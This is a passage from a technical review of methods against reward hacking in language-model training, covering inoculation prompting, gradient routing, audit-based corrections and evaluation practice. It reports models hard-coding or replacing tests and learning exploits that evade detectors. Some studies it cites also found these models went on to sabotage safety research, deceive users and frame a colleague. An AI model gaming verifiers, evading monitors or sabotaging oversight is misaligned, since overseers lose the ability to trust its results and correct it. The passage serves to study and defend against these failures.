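Suppose a model is fine-tuned on hard-coded answers to programming problems, and it gives the next token of one answer a probability of 2%. The gradient on that token's logit has size 0.98. If an instruction to hard-code the answer raises the probability to 90% before training, the gradient is 0.10. In product of experts, a bias-only model that already predicts the label shrinks the gradient in the same way.

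In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that the instruction makes a trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to show it everywhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

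In a second experiment, they first taught a smaller model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as the direct instruction at preventing the model from learning Spanish in general. A similar link between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a formula for the effect:

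T_after − T_before = k · (T* − T_prompt)

T_before and T_after measure how strongly the model shows a trait without the instruction, before and after training. T* is the level the training signal rewards, T_prompt is the level the instruction elicits before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent.

The formula also suggests how inoculation could limit exploits in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy exploits the verifier in 0.1% of its rollouts without the instruction and 90% with it, and training under either condition raises the exploit rate under that condition to 99%. Training without the instruction raises the log-odds of an exploit by 11.5, while training with it raises them by only 2.4. If k is 1, the inoculated policy's exploit rate without the instruction would rise from 0.1% to only about 1%.

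The same method can also keep a model from learning traits that the engineer wants. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, using prompts that asked for brevity. The model learned to be playful but not brief. When the responses were empathetic and playful and the prompts asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait well, because playful responses tend to be empathetic too. A bias-only model that captures part of the real task causes a similar problem.

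### Results in supervised fine-tuning

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test, with an instruction that asked for code that passes only that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, probably because it learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid C#, worked much worse.

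Another experiment tested a spurious correlation of the kind that classifiers learn. Llama 3 8B predicted restaurant review scores from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, while the test data reversed the link. Telling the model about the link during training recovered most of the accuracy lost because of it. Naming the wrong feature, such as food, was much less effective.

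The shortcut always separated high scores from low ones in this training data, so product of experts with a perfect bias-only model would have given the main model no signal for learning to tell them apart. The inoculated model could presumably use what it had already learned about sentiment.

Choosing the instruction is difficult. Across four experiments, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But none of the instructions elicited exploits from Qwen2-7B before training, and several still reduced its exploits afterwards. This does not fit the pattern unless those instructions made exploits more probable without producing any. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct"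 at reducing agreement with users' wrong answers.

An engineer also has to know what behaviour to ask for in the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", reduced broad misbehaviour after training on three datasets. But *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a 2026 post by Arun Jose, reports that more complex traits needed detailed instructions. An engineer who only vaguely suspects an exploit may therefore not know enough to write an effective instruction.

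### Results in reinforcement learning

The evidence that inoculation stops the exploit itself is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy exploited the verifier in nearly 100% of rollouts with the instruction and almost never without it. True accuracy fell early in training and only partly recovered. The policy already rarely used the exploit without being asked before reinforcement learning. Once the policy exploits the verifier in every rollout for a prompt, all the advantages are zero, so the instruction may have protected the policy partly by leaving it little to learn.

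*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, by Wong and colleagues, compared inoculation with penalties and screening in LeetCode experiments. Inoculation gave only partial protection, and its effect varied widely between runs. Some policies rarely used the exploit after the inoculation instruction was removed, while others had learned it almost completely. The instruction that protected best also reduced task accuracy most.

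MacDiarmid and colleagues had a different aim in their November 2025 study of Anthropic's production programming environments. Models that learned to exploit the verifier also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that an instruction presenting exploits as acceptable did not stop the models from using them, but did prevent the wider misbehaviour, and more reliably than the study's other remedies.

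Jose and Stastny reproduced this pattern with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and giving the policy hints about the exploits. Policies that learned to exploit the tests did so in almost every rollout. Without inoculation, these policies also became more likely to deceive users or to frame a colleague for breaking the law, but with it, they were about as likely to do so as policies that had never learned the exploit.

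The timing of the permission seems to matter. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described exploits as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of exploits, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for untreated policies. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents did not override an existing association between exploits and misbehaviour.

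Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their reproduction. Misbehaviour was highest on average with the instruction "please hack", but the rates were low on most tests and the error bars were wide. Vili Kohonen argues that engineers should use inoculation to prevent undesired generalization, not to stop reward hacking. The reinforcement learning results mostly support this advice, since only *Countdown-Code* found that inoculation nearly eliminated the exploit.

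### Removing the instruction does not remove the exploit

The model may still be able to use the exploit after the instruction is removed, and a user can bring the behaviour back by typing something similar to the instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured this in models fine-tuned on reckless advice. In the informative comparisons, 12 to 32% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when a user typed the training instruction.

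To fix this, they replace the English instruction with a new token. They first train the token to represent the unwanted behaviour while keeping the model fixed, then use the token as the instruction during fine-tuning. At deployment they delete the token from the model's vocabulary, so users cannot type it. With this method, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time in the same comparisons.

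The token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could bring much of the behaviour back by searching for a suitable prompt. The method also failed on two other traits, sycophancy and harassment. These risks matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

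### Gradient routing

Deleting parameters goes further than deleting a prompt. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their method GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy samples rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the verifier assigns the usual rewards.
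2. Rollouts that the detector flags update only the forget adapter, with double the usual gradient.
3. All other rollouts update both adapters.
4. Separate *anchor* updates train the policy with only the retain adapter switched on, usually on tasks without the exploit.
5. After training, the engineer deletes the forget adapter.

If the detector catches every exploit in the earlier batch of two correct rollouts, three exploits and three honest failures, GRAFT calculates a mean reward of 0.4 from the unflagged rollouts and a standard deviation of 0.48 from all eight. The correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.24 and the failures −0.83, so the retain adapter learns from nearly the same signal as under screening. But the exploits still train the forget adapter, so training doesn't push the full policy to avoid the detector.

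Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment. Their detector caught exploits that replaced the tests with ones that always pass, but missed all other kinds, such as deleting the rule that each number may be used only once. After fine-tuning on data with a few exploits, the model exploited the verifier in 4.7% of rollouts.

Penalizing flagged rollouts stopped the policy from replacing the tests, but it deleted the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. An engineer relying on the detector would have seen no exploits. With GRAFT, the full policy replaced the tests in up to 38% of rollouts, but its total exploit rate was 1.6% after the adapter was deleted. On a version of the task where exploits were impossible, its solve rate after deletion was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself, since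 the exploit rate was still about 22% when every rollout had updated both adapters.

Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations for how GRAFT affects exploits that the detector misses. A policy that already earns full reward with a flagged exploit may gain nothing by finding another. The forget adapter may also make unflagged exploits more likely, so they cause smaller updates, as in inoculation. Finally, the adapter may already contain features that are useful for exploits in general, and absorb more of each update. The first explanation fits the Countdown-Code run, where the other exploits never became common. The evidence for the other two is limited.

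They also trained a much smaller model on six simple tasks. In one, answers to questions about colour earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the detector did not detect "indeed". A penalized policy learned to say "indeed" all the time. GRAFT avoided this kind of evasion in all six tasks, and its finished policies used fewer exploits than penalized ones.

This remained true when the detector randomly missed half, three quarters or 90% of the exploits it could recognize, although GRAFT's task performance was often lower. Consistently missing the same kinds of exploits can be more harmful. In an addition task, GRAFT's exploit rate was about 60% after the exploits that the detector could and could not recognize were swapped. The detector could then recognize only about a fifth of the exploits that the untrained model produced, so the forget adapter probably had too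 few suitable examples.

These experiments do not show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties led to undetected exploits, and their detectors for reinforcement learning were simple rules rather than language models.

**Gradient routing compared with inoculation.** Africa and Holmes compared both methods in supervised fine-tuning on hard-coded programming solutions. Without treatment, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model hard-coded 94% of answers when a user asked for it and 87% otherwise. The table gives percentages for three treatments:

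| Treatment | Hard-coding when a user asks for it | Hard-coding otherwise | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 80.9 | 5.7 | 60.3 |
| Removable token | 10.4 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| GRAFT | 5.0 | 4.7 | 49.9 |

All three methods nearly stopped unrequested hard-coding, but models trained with the methods that made it harder to bring back also wrote correct code less often. GRAFT reduced correctness more with a Gemma model, which wrote correct code 32.3% of the time with GRAFT and 62.8% with the removable token.

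### Where the parallel with product of experts ends

A bias-only model usually stays fixed and can do little of the real task. But an inoculated policy uses the same parameters with and without the instruction, so nothing confines the exploit to the part the engineer removes. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, longer training sometimes made inoculation less effective, perhaps because it changed how the model processed the instruction.

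Gradient routing only partly separates the parameters. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so an undetected exploit can end up in the retain adapter, and skills needed for the task can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. The anchor updates help prevent this loss of skills. Without them, task performance fell almost to zero on two of the six simple tasks, although leaving them out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code.

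An *inoculation adapter* is closer to a bias-only model. Engineers train it on known exploits alone, freeze it while the rest of the model trains, and then remove it. Ward and colleagues compared it with GRAFT by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on programming transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained exploits, and only a fifth of those exploits were labelled. GRAFT did better, which suggests that continuing to train the removable part helps, though the comparison used one run per method.

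Another difference is that product of experts learns from a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement learning policy learns from its own rollouts. If the policy always uses the exploit, it generates no correct rollouts from which the retained part could learn the task.

Ward and colleagues saw this happen in a sorting task where copying the unsorted list earned reward on some prompts. When the model could not distinguish these prompts from the others, it tried to copy the list on all of them. GRAFT left the rewards unchanged, so the model never learned to sort. Penalties did slightly better because they made attempting to sort worthwhile on more prompts.

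In Countdown-Code, inoculation had a lower exploit rate and better task performance when only half the prompts could be exploited, matching GRAFT on both measures. The prompts that could not be exploited kept supplying correct rollouts.

In a variant called *recontextualization*, the policy generates rollouts without an instruction to exploit the verifier, and the engineer adds one before calculating the update. Because the instruction is absent during generation, the policy can keep producing honest attempts. According to a summary by Anthropic, Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by applying inoculation this way during reinforcement learning.

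## Using audits to correct training and to test the result

Most of the treatments that reduced an exploit relied on information that the verifier doesn't have, such as a rule for spotting edited tests, an instruction that names the exploit, or a person's judgment of 32 rollouts. An audit supplies this information one response at a time. Engineers can feed the results back into training or use them to test whether another method worked. Audits usually cost far more than verifier labels, but Moya and colleagues prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the labels alone are not enough in general.

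### What verifier labels cannot reveal

Let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise. The verifier has no false negatives, so c ≤ R, and an exploit is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. The training record contains every prompt, rollout and verifier label, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness. The proofs compare training runs that share a verifier but differ in which accepted responses are correct.

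Two training runs can produce identical records even if every accepted response is correct in one (c = R) and some accepted responses are exploits in the other. If both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, then at every step they sample the same rollout, the verifier gives it the same label, and the policy gets the same update. A monitor that reads only the record is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either run, so one that detected exploits in 90% of the runs that had them would also raise a false alarm in 90% of clean runs.

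Suppose the engineer knows that exploits exist and wants to identify them. Let c₁ be any assignment with both correct responses and exploits, and let c₂ = R − c₁. Rejected responses are wrong under both assignments, but an accepted response that is correct under one is an exploit under the other. Both assignments produce the same record, so a guess about an accepted response that is right under c₁ is wrong under c₂. The guess's error probabilities under the two assignments therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

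**Selective control.** Let p_G be the probability of a correct response and p_H that of an exploit, averaged over prompts. The aim is to lower p_H without lowering p_G, which might not require identifying each exploit. But no update can achieve this under both the original labels and c₂, because c₂ swaps the two probabilities, so the same update would also have to lower p_G without lowering p_H. If the policy gives one accepted answer 40% of the time and another 30%, shifting probability from the first to the second helps only if the first is the exploit.

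These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment. A penalty on KL divergence, for example, cannot provide one because it uses only the policy and a reference policy. A method may still succeed on a particular task. Moya and colleagues tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient in a small simulation and judged each run under both assignments. Without the penalty, the updates met the aim at none of the recorded times under c₁ and at every recorded time under c₂. With the strongest penalty, they met it less than 25% of the time under c₁ and never under c₂.

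Knowledge of the task can rule out some assignments, much as environment labels identified the spurious feature in the classifier example. If an engineer knows that no acceptable solution replaces the tests, a short program can check for replaced tests and find exploits that no analysis of the reward could reveal.

### Projected audit correction

A correction has to outweigh any pressure towards exploits from the verifier's reward. Take one prompt with three possible responses, one correct, one an exploit and one rejected, and give each its own logit. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability p = p_G + p_H, the log-odds of the exploit relative to the correct answer change at the rate

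(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Training increases the lead of whichever accepted response is already more common, although both earn the same reward. When responses share parameters, the outcome also depends on whether learning to avoid rejected responses favours exploits over correct responses. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. Correctness kept rising when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

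Let g be the gradient of p and h the gradient of the probability of the audited exploits. The simplest correction adds −λh to the verifier's update g, where λ sets the strength. However, some changes make exploits and correct answers more likely together, such as learning the required answer format, and subtracting h can undo these changes. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of h that points along g:

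u = −λ · (h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) · g)

The update is then g + u. Since u is at right angles to g, it doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Acceptance is the sum of p_G and p_H, so if the correction slows the growth of exploits, it speeds up the growth of correct answers by the same amount.

For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, the gradient of p_G is (2, −1) and the gradient of p_H is (2, 1). Then g = (4, 0), and if the audits cover every exploit, h = (2, 1). For each unit of λ, the simple correction lowers the growth rate of exploits by 5 and that of correct answers by 3. The projected correction, −λ · (0, 1), lowers the rate for exploits by 1 per unit of λ and raises the rate for correct answers by 1. The verifier's update alone raises both at a rate of 8, so with the projected correction exploits become rarer only when λ exceeds 8.

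A drawback of projection is that it has a smaller effect on exploits than the simple correction for the same λ. With full coverage and λ = 1, the simple correction gives g − h, the gradient of true correctness, so it is equivalent to using the audit results as the reward.

The main theorem assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy can produce. Under that assumption, exploits become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards exploits. If the correction also stays strong enough relative to the share of exploits among accepted responses, that share falls exponentially towards a limit. A larger λ lowers this limit.

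Partial coverage can work if the gradient from the audited exploits points in roughly the same direction as that from the rest. One way to achieve this is to audit each accepted response with a known probability ρ and divide each audited response's contribution by ρ. With ρ = 0.25, each exploit found counts four times, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average. A small ρ makes the estimate noisy, and the estimate omits exploits that have no chance of being audited.

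The argument also depends on accurate audits and a verifier without false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the policy may produce fewer of them, and total correctness can fall even as exploits become rarer.

### Results with a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B. Each task gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two digits, so the answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying it exploits the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

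Each run lasted 20 rounds and sampled 320 rollouts. The table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five seeds for the trained models:

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | none | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with simple correction | all | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
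| | a quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| | a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to about 72 and lowered correctness by only two points. The audits had a large effect partly because they provide a signal even when the verifier accepts every rollout for a prompt, a case GRPO alone cannot learn from. If six of eight accepted rollouts are exploits, the audit correction can favour the two correct ones, but if all eight are exploits and the engineer audits them all, there is no correct rollout to favour.

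Projection didn't improve the final result, but it helped earlier in training when all accepted responses were audited. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

The runs with full auditing are less informative, because an engineer who can check every accepted response could use the true result as the reward. The runs that audited a quarter of accepted responses are closer to what an engineer could realistically check. But even those runs used a very small model and a single planted exploit that the model had already learned, and a program could audit each answer perfectly.

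Gupta and Joshi describe a cruder use of audits that did less well. In that experiment, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step slowly improved accuracy that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error.

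### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach uses audits only to estimate how often the verifier errs. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a *backward correction* that makes the reward right on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same kind of correction, adapted from work on mislabelled classifier data. If the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ₊ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₋, the corrected reward is

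r̂ = (r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

When both error rates are 0.1, an accepted response scores 1.125 and a rejected one scores −0.125. If errors are random, a correct response averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. But the verifier accepts a reliable exploit every time, so the exploit always scores 1.125, slightly more than the average of 1 for an honest correct answer.

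GRPO's normalization cancels this correction. If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Each accepted rollout has an advantage of (1.125 − 0.1875) / 0.54 = +1.73, the same as with the original rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that normalization cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, such corrections must therefore be applied after normalization.

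El Mansouri and colleagues instead change how GRPO normalizes. One version divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Another uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.25 in this example. Because they used one pair of rates for all prompts, the effect was much like increasing the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. The correction cannot make training favor correct answers over exploits.

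The largest gain with a real reward model was on school mathematics problems, where correcting the rewards raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, trained with Dr. GRPO, from 52.5% to 59.2%. With ordinary GRPO and one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards and the usual normalization, and 79.1% with corrected rewards and the adjusted normalization. The first two results should be almost identical because the usual normalization cancels the correction. Their 3.7-point difference suggests considerable random variation, so the 2.6-point gain from correction with the adjusted normalization is uncertain.

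The estimated rates can also miss exploits. El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positives on wrong answers they made by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to code. A policy may later find a kind of wrong answer that this sample doesn't contain.

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that an engineer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small second verifier. In a test where the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The forward correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy could exploit.

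### Reward and truth during training

Most studies check true performance only occasionally, because checking every rollout takes too many resources. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible, such as the user's role or the tool requested. The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can work out which features determine each decision.

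The true reward is mainly an F1 score, which combines the share of cited features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that the explanation cites. One of the faulty verifiers checks only whether the cited features are *sufficient* to determine the decision, so extra features never lower its score. One late explanation cited eight features when only three were relevant. If the three were among the eight, its sufficiency score would be perfect, but its F1 would be only 0.55.

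Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier and also scored every rollout with the true reward. In the runs with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's reward and the true reward diverged. Within the first third of the steps, the policies in these runs were citing more features than those in any other run, although their explanations were not unusually long. On held-out rules, the first of these runs ended with a sufficiency score of 0.940, while its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

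The table compares several verifiers. The middle column is each verifier's own score late in training, and the last column is the true reward on held-out rules. Where there are two figures, they come from two seeds.

| What the verifier checks | Verifier's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact relevance of the cited features | 0.932 / 0.887 | 0.838 / 0.905 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 1.000 / 0.988 | 0.667 / 0.639 |
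| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Cited features, as read by a language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Relevance under outdated rules | 0.619 / 0.458 | 0.875 / 0.840 |

The verifier's score is almost useless for estimating the true reward here. It was 1.000 for one of the worst policies and one of the best, and lowest for the outdated rules, which did no clear harm. The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted nearly every rollout, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

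How well a verifier ranked responses was a better guide. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known true rewards and recorded how often it scored the worse one higher, counting ties as half an error. This *selection error* was 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504 for the verifier that checked only the decision, which was no better than chance. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. Among verifiers with the same selection error, those that scored too high did more damage.

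In a second implementation, training on sufficiency lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, by 0.017 to 0.096. The average drop in the original runs was 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The check before training can therefore show that a verifier is risky but can't predict how much harm the verifier will do.

### Testing a treated policy

A test of any treatment needs to measure at least the exploit rate with the loophole open and task accuracy with it closed. Both are needed because a policy that has learned nothing can have a low exploit rate, and one that solves problems honestly with the loophole closed may still cheat when it is open. The exploit rate should count every attempt to use the exploit, including attempts in otherwise correct solutions, since screening with a perfect detector failed because such solutions were rewarded.

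The measurements need two comparison runs. An untreated run with the loophole open shows whether the policy would have learned the exploit at all. A run trained with the loophole closed shows how much accuracy the treatment loses. Comparing the treated policy only with its starting model can mislead. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so a test should include more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

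Two runs with identical settings can learn an exploit at very different times, so treated and untreated training should each be run with several seeds. Deng and colleagues trained ten policies with each of eight setups and repeatedly split each group of ten into two sets of five. The median step at which exploits reached half of all rollouts differed between the two sets by 23.5% on average. Changing the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt also changed that step, so treated and untreated runs should use the same values for both.

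A few successful runs are weak evidence that a treatment works reliably. If it fails in 40% of runs, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

The environment should contain at least one exploit that the detector was not built to catch, and the test should count every exploit the policy uses. Otherwise a policy that switches exploits will appear to have stopped exploiting the reward, as the penalized Countdown-Code policy would have. Judges have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe fine-tuning judges to reject the short texts that had fooled them. This prevented the collapses seen in earlier training runs, but a new search found other texts that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

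An average score can hide an exploit even when it measures true performance. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their policies on real access rules that were not in the training data. The policy trained on sufficiency had the highest F1 score, 0.779, because it cited nearly every feature and many features happened to be relevant. But the share of its citations that were relevant tied for the lowest of any policy. Reporting this share separately would have shown that the policy was adding irrelevant citations.

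### Tuning when the true reward is hidden

Every treatment has settings, such as the penalty size, correction strength or stopping step. In most of the experiments, researchers chose them using the true reward or knowledge of the exploit. The verifier's reward is no substitute for this information. In the Qwen2-0.5B experiment, choosing the run with more accepted responses would have favored plain GRPO (99.4% accepted, 2.2% correct) over the fully audited projected correction (98.9% accepted, 97.2% correct). Engineers face the same difficulty when they tune classifiers by average accuracy without group labels.

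An engineer therefore needs audited responses from each candidate policy, because responses from the starting model may not contain an exploit that the policy learns during training. If the verifier has no false negatives, true accuracy is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of audited accepted responses that are correct. Auditing some rejected responses would show whether false negatives are common.

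The number of audits needed depends on the decision they inform. If 100 randomly chosen accepted responses contain no exploits, the true share of exploits among accepted responses is probably below 3%. An engineer needs about 430 audits per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy with 5% exploits and one with 10%. An engineer who can run only a few audits can therefore rule out a policy that exploits the verifier most of the time, but can't fine-tune a penalty.

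Auditing a random sample of responses gives an unbiased estimate of the exploit rate. Auditing suspicious responses, such as answers that recur across many prompts, may find an exploit sooner but overestimates the rate unless the engineer corrects for how those responses were selected. Repeating the audits during training also shows when an exploit appears, while it is still worthwhile to return to an earlier checkpoint.

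The final test needs audits that played no part in training or tuning. If the auditor used in training can make mistakes, the test should ideally use a different one. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against a reasoning judge and whose responses also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as ground truth.
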